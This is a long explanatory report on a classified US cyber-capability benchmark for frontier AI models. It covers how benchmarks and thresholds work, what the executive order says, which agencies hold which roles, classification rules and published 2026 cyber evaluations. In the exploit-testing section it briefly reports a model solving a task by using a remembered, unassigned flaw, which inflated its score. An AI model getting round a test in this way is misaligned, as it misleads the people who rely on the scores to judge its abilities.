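# Classified benchmarks for frontier AI models: what they measure, who sets them and who can check them

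## Benchmarks, thresholds and classification: the terms explained

The US government uses a test to decide which AI models it asks developers to show it before release. The test measures a model's skill in cyber operations, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. It is classified, so the public cannot see the questions or the score that brings a model under the rule.

The test is based on Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on June 2, 2026, and which was published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). A model that reaches the secret level becomes a "covered frontier model" ("frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable current models). The order does not define that term, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Working out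 what the designation could mean therefore starts with how such tests generally work and what US secrecy rules allow an agency to hide.

### From task to score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, for measuring what a model can do. Nobody can measure "cyber capability" directly, so designers pick tasks that stand in for it. Each task is called a test item. In a cyber benchmark, an item might be a copy of a program with a known flaw, plus an instruction to break in and retrieve a hidden string of text. In each run, called a trial, the tester gives the model an item and lets it work until it submits an answer or runs out of time.

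A grader then marks the trial. If the answer is a hidden string, a short script is enough. For open-ended work, another language model often marks the output against a written rubric, and careful testers compare a sample of its marks with those of human graders. Finally, the tester combines the marks into one number, usually the share of items the model got right. Much of this vocabulary comes from *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links government AI testing in nine countries and the European Union. The guide uses "protocol" to mean the whole procedure, from choosing items to scoring outputs.

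A model's final score shows less about its general ability than it seems to. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from NIST, the US government's standards institute, separates a model's accuracy on the fixed test items from its accuracy on similar questions in general. Testers can count the first directly but have to estimate the second, which is the one a security official needs because real targets will not be among the test items. If 50 items were a random draw from all the relevant tasks, a score of 60 percent would have a 95 percent margin of error of about 14 points either way.

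### The parameters

Two testers can run the same items on the same model and report very different scores. Seven choices, called parameters, determine what a result means.

| Parameter | What someone has to choose | How it can change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Which items, and how hard | Items that are too easy or too hard give every model nearly the same score |
| Model version | Which build, on whose servers, with safeguards on or off | A model that refuses a hacking task fails it, whatever its skill |
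| Tools | The software around the model, which runs its code, manages its memory and handles errors | Better software can raise the score of an unchanged model |
| Budget | How much computing, time or text the model may use on a task | More reasoning generally raises the score, at a higher cost |
| Attempts | How many tries the model gets at each task | More tries mean more chances of one success |
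| Scoring rule | What counts as solved, and how the marks combine | Counting the best try gives a higher number than averaging all tries |
| Threshold | The score at which a rule applies | The score stays the same, but a lower threshold brings in more models |

A model's score depends on how many attempts it gets and how the scoring rule combines them. If a model succeeds in three of ten attempts at a task, it gets full marks under a rule that requires at least one success, 0.3 under an average, and zero under a majority rule. Which rule is appropriate depends on the use. An attacker who can retry freely needs only one success, while a company that relies on a model to repair its software cares about the average. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, so a model that solves a task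 one time in ten will solve it at least once in ten attempts about 65 percent of the time.

Software developers already exploit this. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of coding agents, notes that an agent that produces 40 mediocre patches and picks the best may beat one that produces strong individual patches. The strategy depends on reliably picking the best attempt, which is often hard in ordinary programming but often easy in hacking, because a break-in either works or it doesn't.

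The software surrounding a model can affect its score more than the choice of model does. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected scores from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, by now an old Anthropic model, scored 45.9 percent with a standard set of surrounding software and 55.4 percent with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. Six leading models, all running on the standard software, scored within 4.9 points of each other. Changing the software therefore moved the score about twice as far as changing the model did. If a threshold were set at 50 percent, Claude Opus 4.5 would fall below it with the standard software and above it with Claude Code, yet most published scores don't state which software was used.

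That comparison comes from a public leaderboard and a position paper written to argue a case, and the effect varies between benchmarks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how consistently different sets of surrounding software rank the same models on the same tasks. Its reliability figure was 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of published research, and only 0.15 for a web-browsing benchmark (with a wide interval, from almost zero to 0.58). The choice of software can therefore determine the ranking on one benchmark and barely change it on another, so its effect has to be checked for each benchmark.

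Elicitation is the effort a tester makes to bring out a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, time and reduced safeguards. It applies to several rows of the table. With too little elicitation, a tester may conclude that a model cannot do something when it only failed to do it under default settings. Testers also commonly make the opposite mistake, overstating a model's ability by repeatedly adjusting prompts on the same items used for the final score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore recommends using a handful of items for first experiments, roughly 70 to 80 percent for tuning, and the remaining 20 to 30 percent, which the tester should not look at beforehand, for the reported score. Its guide covers simpler tests than the long, tool-using tasks of a cyber benchmark, but its practices also apply to many of those tasks.

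### Four things that can be public or secret

People tend to speak of "a secret test" as if secrecy were a single switch. Whoever runs a benchmark actually has four separate decisions to make:

- the items, meaning the tasks themselves and their answers;
- the method, meaning the model version, tools, budget, attempts and scoring rule;
- the threshold;
- the results, meaning the scores of particular models and any official decision that rests on them.

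Any combination of secret and public parts is possible. Many tests keep their items secret but publish their method, because a model that has trained on the items scores higher than it would on unseen ones. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation program works roughly this way. According to Defense One (2026), it supplies "blind" data, which developers are not supposed to train on, together with common metrics and scoring. An outsider cannot rerun such a test but can still judge whether its design makes sense.

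Outsiders lose more when the method is secret than when the threshold or the results are, because they need the method to interpret the other two. They can learn little from hearing that a model scored 48 percent, or that the threshold is 50 percent, if they don't know how many attempts the model had and what tools it could use. If the method is public but the threshold is secret, a developer could build a similar test and roughly estimate its own model's score, but still not know whether the rule applies. If the results are secret, nobody outside can check whether officials treat similar models alike.

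The case for secrecy also differs for each part of a test. A test item may contain a working attack on software that people still use. A threshold is just a number, so hiding it needs a separate justification. There may be one, since a developer could hold a model's score just below a known threshold, and a foreign government could learn what the US considers dangerous. The items, method and threshold of the test under Executive Order 14409 are all out of public view, and officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

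### How US classification works

Presidents have set most of the rules on government secrets by executive order, with Congress adding statutes on particular points, as the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* explains. The basic text is the Obama administration's *Classified National Security Information* (2009), also known as Executive Order 13526. Under it, four conditions must hold before an official may classify anything:

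1. The official has the authority to classify.
2. The government owns or controls the information, or it came into being by or for the government.
3. The information falls into a listed category. The list includes intelligence methods, cryptology, technological matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems.
4. The official has reasonable grounds to expect that a leak could damage national security, and can identify or describe that damage.

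A government cyber benchmark could fit several of those categories. It could be classified even if each of its tasks were harmless and public, because officials may classify a compilation if the items together reveal something that they do not reveal individually and that itself meets the standard for classification.

The authority to classify belongs to the president and vice president, to agency heads and others whom the president designates, and to officials with a written delegation. Many more people apply the markings, because anyone who copies or summarizes classified material must carry its marking forward, and does not need classification authority to do so. If an analyst repeats classified test scores in a memo, for example, the memo is also classified.

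The three classification levels depend on the harm that officials expect from a leak: "damage" to national security for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. Officials in doubt between two levels must choose the lower, and they must not classify information at all if they seriously doubt the need to. The rule against classifying in such cases does not give anyone a right to go to court. Executive Order 14409 calls for a "classified" process without naming a level.

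To read classified information, a person needs an official finding of eligibility (usually called a clearance), a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. A Top Secret clearance from an earlier project does not by itself allow a university researcher to read a classified AI benchmark, because someone in the government must also agree that the researcher needs that particular information for official work.

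The Obama administration's order also bars officials from classifying information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. They must set a date or event for declassification, normally within ten years and, in all but a few cases, within 25. A benchmark for AI models is likely to be useless long before then. People with authorized access may challenge a classification they think is improper, and appeal to a panel of senior officials from several agencies. An outsider can request a declassification review and appeal to the same panel, but has to argue without having seen the document. The people who already work with a secret benchmark are therefore best placed to notice any mistake it hides.

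### Classified or merely unpublished

Many secrets in AI testing are not classified. A private test set, for example, is a set of test items that a company or research group withholds to keep scores valid. The government neither owns nor controls it, so the classification order does not apply, and the owner can publish it at any time. An employee who leaks it risks dismissal or a lawsuit, while someone who leaks classified information can face criminal penalties.

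Government documents can also be unpublished without being classified. Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone may request a federal agency's records, and the agency must release them unless an exemption applies. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information. Agencies can also withhold unclassified information under Exemption 3, if another statute protects it, or under Exemption 5, if it consists of internal deliberations or privileged legal advice.

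The distinction matters for the voluntary framework, which sets the terms on which developers submit models under Executive Order 14409. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House finished it by the August 1 deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that in October the government refused a request for the seven-page text, citing Exemptions 1, 3 and 5 together. Declassifying the framework might therefore not be enough to release it.

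### The agencies

Five federal bodies come up often in this subject. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and makes and breaks codes. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department, develops measurement methods and technical standards, including encryption standards for public use. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST, tests AI models and writes guidance on how to test them. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, directs the defense of civilian federal computer systems. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) coordinates cyber policy from the White House.

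CAISI works more openly than the NSA. In January 2026 it posted its draft practices for benchmark testing online and asked for public comment for 60 days, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The NSA does much of its work in secret, and its director decides which models are covered. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, considers it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to attack-test the top models. He reported on December 6, without naming his sources, that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". Executive Order 14409, however, describes a voluntary arrangement and disclaims any licensing requirement.

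## Executive Order 14409: who sets the test and the threshold

Nearly all the published rules on the test, the threshold and early access to models are in Section 3 of the order, which fits on one page of the Federal Register. The section's opening sentence assigns the work, clause (a) covers the test and the threshold, clause (b) covers the voluntary framework, and clause (c) covers licensing.

### Who builds the test

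Trump gave three cabinet members 60 days, until August 1, to develop the test and design the framework: the treasury secretary; the defense secretary (the "Secretary of War" in the order), acting through the director of the NSA; and the homeland security secretary, acting through the director of CISA. They also had to consult the White House chief of staff, acting through the national cyber director, who heads ONCD; the president's assistant for science and technology; and the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST.

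The three builders must consult others but don't have to follow their advice, and those consulted have no vote or veto. NIST therefore has only an advisory role, even though the problem is largely one of measurement, which is NIST's specialty.

The second sentence of clause (a) has a different list of officials, which leaves out Treasury and Commerce. It gives "such a determination" to the NSA director, who consults the national cyber director, the science assistant, the CISA director and, as appropriate, other Defense Department officials.

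| Official | Test, threshold and framework | "Such a determination" |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury secretary | Develops | Not named |
| NSA director, for the defense secretary | Develops | Decides |
| CISA director, for the homeland security secretary | Develops | Gives advice |
| National cyber director, for the chief of staff | Gives advice | Gives advice |
| Assistant to the president for science and technology | Gives advice | Gives advice |
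| NIST director, for the commerce secretary | Gives advice | Not named |

The order names no lead agency, though readers have inferred one. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm analysis, describes a group of agencies led by the NSA. The Congressional Research Service puts the NSA first for the benchmark and Treasury first for the framework. An intelligence agency's director clearly has the final say on some decision, but which decision still has to be established.

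### What the NSA director determines

Under the first sentence of clause (a), the three departments "determine the threshold" that makes a model a covered frontier model. The next sentence begins "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA". "Such a determination" could mean the choice of the threshold, the decision that a particular model has reached it, or both.

Grammatically, "determination" more likely refers to the threshold, because that is what the departments "determine" in the previous sentence. But on that reading, the order would give the decision to three departments and then, in the next sentence, leave it to only one of them. It would also leave nobody in charge of designating individual models. Clause (b) has developers work out designations with "the Federal Government" but doesn't name an official.

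If "determination" means the designation of a model, both problems go away, because the three departments set the level together and the NSA director decides which models reach it. Rosen and O'Brien read the text this way in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI*, a commentary from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The law firm Wilson Sonsini also reads the order as giving the director authority over whether a model qualifies. The phrase "such a" fits a decision that is made repeatedly, as designations are. The drafters probably meant this, although no public document settles it.

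Who sets the threshold affects whose concerns it reflects. Treasury looks after banks and CISA looks after civilian networks, and either might want a lower threshold than an agency focused mainly on military systems and foreign intelligence. If the NSA director sets the threshold alone, Treasury has no formal say.

It is also unclear whether the threshold itself is classified. In the order, the word "classified" describes the benchmarking process, and no separate sentence classifies the threshold. The Next Web reports that the threshold is classified too. The order's wording allows this reading, since the classified process could include both assessing models and determining the threshold.

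The assessments that developers and researchers may see "as appropriate" are presumably the results for individual models. The clause does not guarantee developers access to the threshold, the tasks or the scoring rule. According to The Next Web, officials may share the threshold with developers "as appropriate", but a company would need staff with security clearances to receive it.

### The 30-day access period

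Under clause (b), a developer in the voluntary framework may ask whether a model under development is covered, give the government access to a covered model, and work with the government to choose the trusted partners that get the model early.

The government has access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". Many reports leave out the partners. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) says the government has 30 days to assess models "before they are released", and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* has much the same wording. The Washington Times (2026) correctly reported that, under an earlier draft, the preview came before release to partners, "let alone the general public".

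Suppose a company plans to give a model to a group of banks and software firms on October 1. The government could have it from September 1. The public would get it some time after October 1, but the order doesn't say how long after. Someone who had read only the usual version would expect the public release on October 1. The word "other" also implies that the government counts as a trusted partner, the first to get the model.

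The 30 days apply only to a model that is already covered. Somebody has to test a model to find out whether it is covered, and the order sets no time limit for that test. The government might therefore have access for more than 30 days in total. Or a company might submit a nearly finished model, and both steps would have to fit into the same few weeks. Officials seem to prefer late submissions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that in August they encouraged companies to share models as close to public release as possible.

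The clock also depends on a release to partners. If a company releases a model straight to the public, or keeps it for its own staff, the order gives no date to count back from. O'Brien argues that the NSA should explicitly look at internal models, because companies use their most capable models internally first, often long before release. His colleague Theo Bearman adds that 30 days may be too short, because outside evaluators have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies gave them. The order provides no extension if the government hasn't finished by day 30.

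### The ban on licensing and the denial of rights

Clause (c) bars reading Section 3 as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A company can decline to take part without penalty under the order. The Congressional Research Service sees a potential gap in coverage if major developers stay out.

The ban applies only to "this section", and Section 5(a) preserves agencies' powers under other laws. Wilson Sonsini notes that clause (c) does not address export controls, and that a model designated for its cyber capabilities would be a strong candidate for them. The Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models on June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order.

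*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the result is licensing in practice. Its other main evidence is the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On June 26 OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The think tank argues that OpenAI could hardly have refused the government's request two weeks after what had happened to Anthropic.

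That is an inference about OpenAI's motives, though a reasonable one. Both episodes came before the framework was complete, so they are evidence of what the government can obtain through other powers and informal requests, but little evidence of how the framework itself works. Clause (c) does not stop the government from using either method. Ropes & Gray foresaw a milder form of this, in which a voluntary scheme that most big companies join becomes the standard everyone else has to meet.

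Under Section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. Executive orders routinely include such a provision. A developer therefore cannot sue under the order if it thinks the NSA misjudged its model, or if its trade secrets leak during the 30 days. A company that felt forced to submit a model also could not sue under the order to enforce clause (c)'s ban on licensing, and would have to rely on some other law.

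### What the order leaves undefined

Some of the gaps are ordinary, because an executive order usually leaves detail to agencies. What is unusual is that the agencies filled them in private. The published text does not settle:

- What "advanced cyber capabilities" are. Finding a flaw, writing code that exploits it and running a whole attack unaided are different skills, and the order doesn't choose among them. Wilson Sonsini expects the definition to emerge from the classified process.
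- What a "covered frontier model" is, apart from a model that reaches the threshold.
- How often the threshold changes. The departments must "maintain" the benchmarking process, which suggests updates, but there is no schedule and no duty to tell anyone about a change.
- How long a developer waits for an answer on whether its model is covered.
- How a developer can appeal. Wilson Sonsini concludes that participants have limited ability to challenge a designation, since the record is classified and there is no defined standard to argue from.
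- Who qualifies as a trusted partner. The order states a purpose, which is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, but sets no criteria.
- What happens if the government finds something alarming. Bearman wanted the framework to set out how companies will act on the findings before they release a model further.

The partner criteria matter commercially as well as for security. A bank or software company that gets a powerful model weeks before its rivals can repair its systems and learn to use the model first. Section 2 of the order separately directs CISA to help agencies, local governments and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get covered models "where appropriate", but doesn't make these organizations trusted partners.

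### From 90 days to 30

Trump was due to sign the order on May 21, with technology executives invited to the White House, but he called off the signing a few hours beforehand. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he told reporters, according to CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*. He also feared that the order "could have been a blocker", according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026). Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) reports that his concern was the American lead over China.

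Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* repeats two explanations from Politico for why Trump changed his mind. One is that David Sacks, his former AI adviser, warned him the night before that federal review could slow companies down and help China, and that a voluntary scheme might one day become mandatory. The other is that the chief executives Trump wanted at the ceremony couldn't come.

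Gizmodo also printed the whole May draft. The order Trump signed on June 2 differs from it in substance in two places, both in Section 3. The draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access, and the signed order allows 30. BGR, a lobbying firm, reports that some in the industry had pushed for 14. The draft's list of officials to consult named the NIST director directly, while the signed order names the commerce secretary, acting through that director.

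The rest of Section 3 is almost identical. The sentence about "such a determination" is the same word for word, so the ambiguity remains. The ban on licensing is also the same word for word, so Trump did not win that concession by waiting. Sean Cooksey of BGR, formerly counsel to Vice President JD Vance, judged that Sacks had won the delay but "lost the war". Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) also concludes that the core of the draft survived, including the classified government review.

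The Commerce change is harder to interpret. It may only be protocol, because NIST is part of the Commerce Department. It also gives the department that runs export controls a place in the consultations, and Wilson Sonsini reads it as a reminder that the president can demand information from companies. It did not obviously strengthen NIST's own testers at CAISI. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office notes that, a week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI.

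### What is known of the framework

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft of the voluntary framework, The Next Web reports, and the White House completed it by the August 1 deadline. On August 3 an official said it was unclassified but this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The refusal in October nevertheless relied partly on the exemption for classified information. On August 4 officials briefed invited companies at the White House, and most of what the public knows comes from anonymous sources who heard about those meetings. Several outlets published similar details within two days, but their sources may overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

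According to Axios, the framework defines a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. A closed-source model stays on its developer's servers, while the developer of an "open-weight" model publishes the numbers that make it work so others can download and change it. Axios' sources said the framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, heard the same from a person familiar with the briefing.

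If the report is accurate, this definition fits the order badly. Clause (a) covers a model because of its measured cyber capabilities, but "national security risk" is much broader. "State-of-the-art" is relative to other models, so a model could drop out of the definition when better ones appeared, even if its own cyber capabilities had not changed. Perhaps the framework's definition is a first filter and the classified threshold is applied afterwards, but nobody has reported how the two are related.

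The order also makes no distinction between open and closed models. The framework introduced the exemption for open models, which is the best-supported part of the reporting. Three people familiar with the policy confirmed it to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Axios adds that the framework explicitly rules out reading it as a restriction on open models after their release. But Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials told the companies they were considering extending the framework to open models.

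One reason to leave out open models is that they were less capable than the best closed ones when the framework appeared. Another is that the most important open models come from Chinese companies that would be unlikely to volunteer. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a lobbyist who thought the framework was never the right tool for them. Neither reason applies to an American open model that reached the threshold. An early look would arguably be more valuable for such a model, because its developer cannot take it back once people have downloaded it.

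Smaller companies disagree about whether the exemption helps them. They escape the review, but Nolan found that some worry that customers will move to closed models that look government-approved. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports that companies outside the briefing may not volunteer for a review whose terms they haven't seen.

Under other reported terms, the government would keep submitted models in high-security environments during the 30 days, with detailed logs of who used them, and officials from several offices would take part in the review. Axios also reports that "employees would be limited from accessing models", which Nolan takes to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the limit would considerably hinder a company that uses its unreleased models for research, and the order doesn't require it. But the phrase could also refer to government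 employees, whom the order's mention of "insider-risk" would cover.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10. It remained unpublished on October 13, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (2026) listed what was still unknown, including whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

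"We want access to all the models," the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference on August 27, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). That goes well beyond Section 3, which provides for access only to covered models, and only if developers agree. But "access" could mean using a model through the company's ordinary service, running a copy inside a government system, or receiving one for security testing. Kosiba named no companies, and didn't say whether any had handed over an unreleased model or whether the program was running.

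A separate presidential memorandum of June 5 probably explains part of the remark. It directs national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff, which makes the NSA a customer for these models as well as their examiner. Defense One, citing the New York Times, reports that the agency already uses Anthropic's Mythos experimentally to test the defenses of US military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones.

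### The case for discretion

The administration has not published a full defense of these arrangements. Mitchell's report mentions two reasons for keeping the framework private: national security, and the fact that the document is still changing. According to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026), Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, thought it would be "insane" for spy agencies not to see advanced hacking models early, but he also wanted the Commerce Department to have a role.

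One argument is that public rulemaking is too slow. With a draft, a comment period and a reasoned reply, it often takes a year or more, by which time the models in question are obsolete. Another is that agencies now feel able to examine a model themselves, according to a former federal official, who told CyberScoop that earlier government testing had involved "a lot of hand holding" by the companies. The order's text only partly supports the argument about speed. One person makes the final decision, which should save time, but that person has no deadline for answering a developer, and the framework reportedly spreads the review over several offices.

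Another argument for leaving the threshold out of the order is that threats change. The departments can move the threshold and replace stale tasks without going back to the president. This is an advantage, since any number set in June 2026 might have been out of date by the autumn. But the order doesn't require the departments to revise the test, and it limits the test to cyber capabilities. Bearman would add chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and the automation of AI research. Moving a cyber threshold won't help if the next serious danger comes from one of those.

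The case for secrecy is strongest for the test itself. A published set of tasks would show foreign governments which attacks the US can recognize. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a critic of the framework's secrecy, accepts that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but sees none for hiding how the program works. The order's wording supports this distinction, because it applies the word "classified" only to the benchmarking process. Publishing a deadline for answers, an appeal procedure or the qualifications for trusted partners would reveal nothing about what the NSA can detect.

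Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* compares the order with drug approval, vehicle safety and environmental permits, which normally involve some mix of published criteria, public comment and reviewable records. Defenders could fairly answer that those systems are compulsory while the order's review is voluntary, and that companies need less protection from a review they volunteer for. That answer is weaker if companies aren't really free to refuse, and the GPT-5.6 launch gives some reason to doubt that they are.

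### One official who sets the standard and applies it

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 9, 2026) objects more specifically to the NSA director's role. It reads the order as having the director both set the standard for a covered model and decide which models meet it, with no outside validation, so no independent expert could catch a mistake.

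A threshold limits an official only if it is set before the score is known and doesn't change afterwards. Suppose the threshold is 60 percent and a model scores 58. An official who is worried about the model can lower the threshold to 55. If a model from a favored company scores 62, the same official can raise the threshold to 65. Either change could pass for a routine update, and because the threshold is secret, no outsider would know about it. If someone else set the threshold, that person would at least have to agree to the change. The order requires the departments to determine a threshold by August 1, but doesn't stop anyone from changing it after a test.

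Whether the objection fully holds depends on what "such a determination" covers. If it covers both the threshold and the designation, the Federation is right. If it covers only the designation, which seems more likely, three departments set the threshold together and the overlap is partial. The NSA director is still one of the three and probably has the most hacking expertise, so the others may well defer. If the phrase covers only the threshold, the order doesn't identify who applies it, which is not much better.

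The director must consult the CISA director and the national cyber director, which provides some internal check. Both can hold the necessary clearances and might notice if the threshold were moved for convenience, but they have no veto and answer to the same president. The Federation would add outside assessors but leave the final decision with officials, so it objects to the lack of a second opinion rather than to the NSA's authority as such.

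The NSA's own interest in the models makes a second opinion more valuable. Each time the director designates a model, the framework invites its developer to give the government early access, and the agency's deputy director has said that it wants access to all the models. A lower threshold would lead to more of these invitations. Clause (b) calls for "use" requirements on that access, which could keep a model submitted for testing out of the NSA's operations. Only the government and the companies it briefed can know whether the framework contains such a limit.

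## Cyber tests of frontier models: what a classified benchmark could measure

Outsiders don't know what the classified benchmark contains, so they have to infer what it could measure from the cyber tests that AI developers, security companies and the British government published in 2026. Those tests are a reasonable guide, since the agencies had only 60 days to build the benchmark and may well have started from existing tests. But the NSA could have built something quite different.

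Testers give models four main kinds of task: solving isolated puzzles, finding flaws in real software, turning a known flaw into a working attack, and carrying out long attacks on a simulated network.

### Isolated puzzles

Break-in tasks with a hidden string of text are called capture-the-flag challenges, after an exercise from human hacking contests. Each puzzle tests one skill.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, reports on a model that Anthropic announced on April 7 and gave only to selected organizations because of its skill at hacking. The institute sorts its puzzles into four levels, and Mythos Preview solved the expert ones 73 percent of the time, averaged over five runs of up to 50 million tokens each. (A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one.) No model could complete any expert puzzle before April 2025.

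The institute later gave 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview and 71.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Mythos Preview's April figure was four points higher, which would put it ahead of GPT-5.5. A rerun, a different selection of puzzles or a different version of the model could each explain the difference, which would decide whether a rule with a 70 percent threshold covered Mythos Preview.

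Puzzles no longer distinguish the best models very well. OpenAI retired its own puzzle set because models had come too close to a perfect score, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its report on the tests and safeguards of a model it released in September. The government could still use puzzles as a cheap first screen and save the expensive tests for models that pass.

### Finding flaws in real software

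Here the tester gives the model a real program and asks it to find a security flaw. Scoring is awkward because nobody knows how many flaws the program has, so the tester can't calculate what share the model found.

One way around this is to use old versions of programs with flaws that people have since fixed. SEC-bench Pro has 183 such flaws, from the parts of two web browsers that run the code in web pages. GPT-6 Astra scored 85.4 percent on it, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The method's weakness is that a model may have read about an old flaw during training.

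Another way is to set a goal that the model can't reach without breaking into current software. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests models for their developers, describes FrontierCyber, a set of 226 such challenges on real products. Irregular plants no flaws in the products. Some challenges require the model to discover a new flaw, and others can be solved with a known one. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 challenges, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. During the tests, Astra found a previously unknown flaw in a widely used database system that let it run its own commands on the server.

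Irregular had sorted the challenges by expected difficulty. Astra solved 63 percent of the easy ones, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones, but none of the seven in the top tier. GPT-5.6 Sol also did slightly better on hard challenges than on medium ones. Even specialists, then, can't reliably predict which tasks will be difficult for a model, which is a problem for any threshold of the form "solves hard tasks".

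*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the AI research group Epoch AI, found no public benchmark in June that measured flaw-finding alone and still left top models room to improve. It used real-world counts instead. Serious flaws recorded for 21 large organizations were 142 percent above the 2025 average in April and 262 percent above it in May, just after Mythos Preview came out. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free usage to the search, so more searching might explain much of the rise. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of internet software, received reports of one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that it was unclear how much better Mythos Preview was for the same money.

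### Turning a flaw into a working attack

A flaw is useful only to an attacker who can write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something the system should prevent. In an exploit test, the tester tells the model where the flaw is and asks it to write the exploit.

*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports how Anthropic's models did on two such benchmarks from university researchers. One of them, ExploitBench, has 41 flaws, all now repaired, in the engine that runs web-page code in Chrome. It gives partial credit for 16 steps, up to running any code the attacker chooses. A model has 300 turns per trial and three trials in each of two versions of the test. In one version, the surrounding software prompts a model that stops early to continue. Counting both versions, Mythos Preview reached the top step on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other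 model reached it on any flaw with the same software.

By September GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, counting its best result from five attempts at each flaw. OpenAI suspects the score is too high. On one task the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different old flaw from memory. OpenAI therefore built a new version from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after the model's training data ended. According to noze, Astra scored 39.0 percent on it and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.5 percent. The newer flaws may also be harder, so memory may not explain the whole drop from 100 to 39 percent. Still, a designer who relied on the older set would have learned very little about future attacks.

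ExploitGym is broader, with 898 repaired flaws in Chrome's engine, the Linux operating system and other software. With two hours per task, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157, or 226 if successes through a different flaw also count. The benchmark's designers told Epoch AI that perhaps 60 to 70 percent of the flaws allow this kind of attack, so 157 successes is 17 percent of all tasks but about 27 percent of the feasible ones. OpenAI later ran a revised list of 869 tasks with a limit on tokens but none on time, and Astra scored 42.4 percent. Because the task list and the limits both changed, the gap between Astra's score and Mythos Preview's isn't a reliable measure of progress.

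The order doesn't specify whether to measure a model's ability to find flaws or to exploit them, and the choice could affect which models it covers. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reported that the model had improved at identifying flaws but was "substantially behind Mythos 5 in its ability to exploit them". A benchmark built mostly from flaw-finding tasks might put both models above the threshold, while one built mostly from exploit tasks might cover only Mythos 5.

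### Attacks on a whole network

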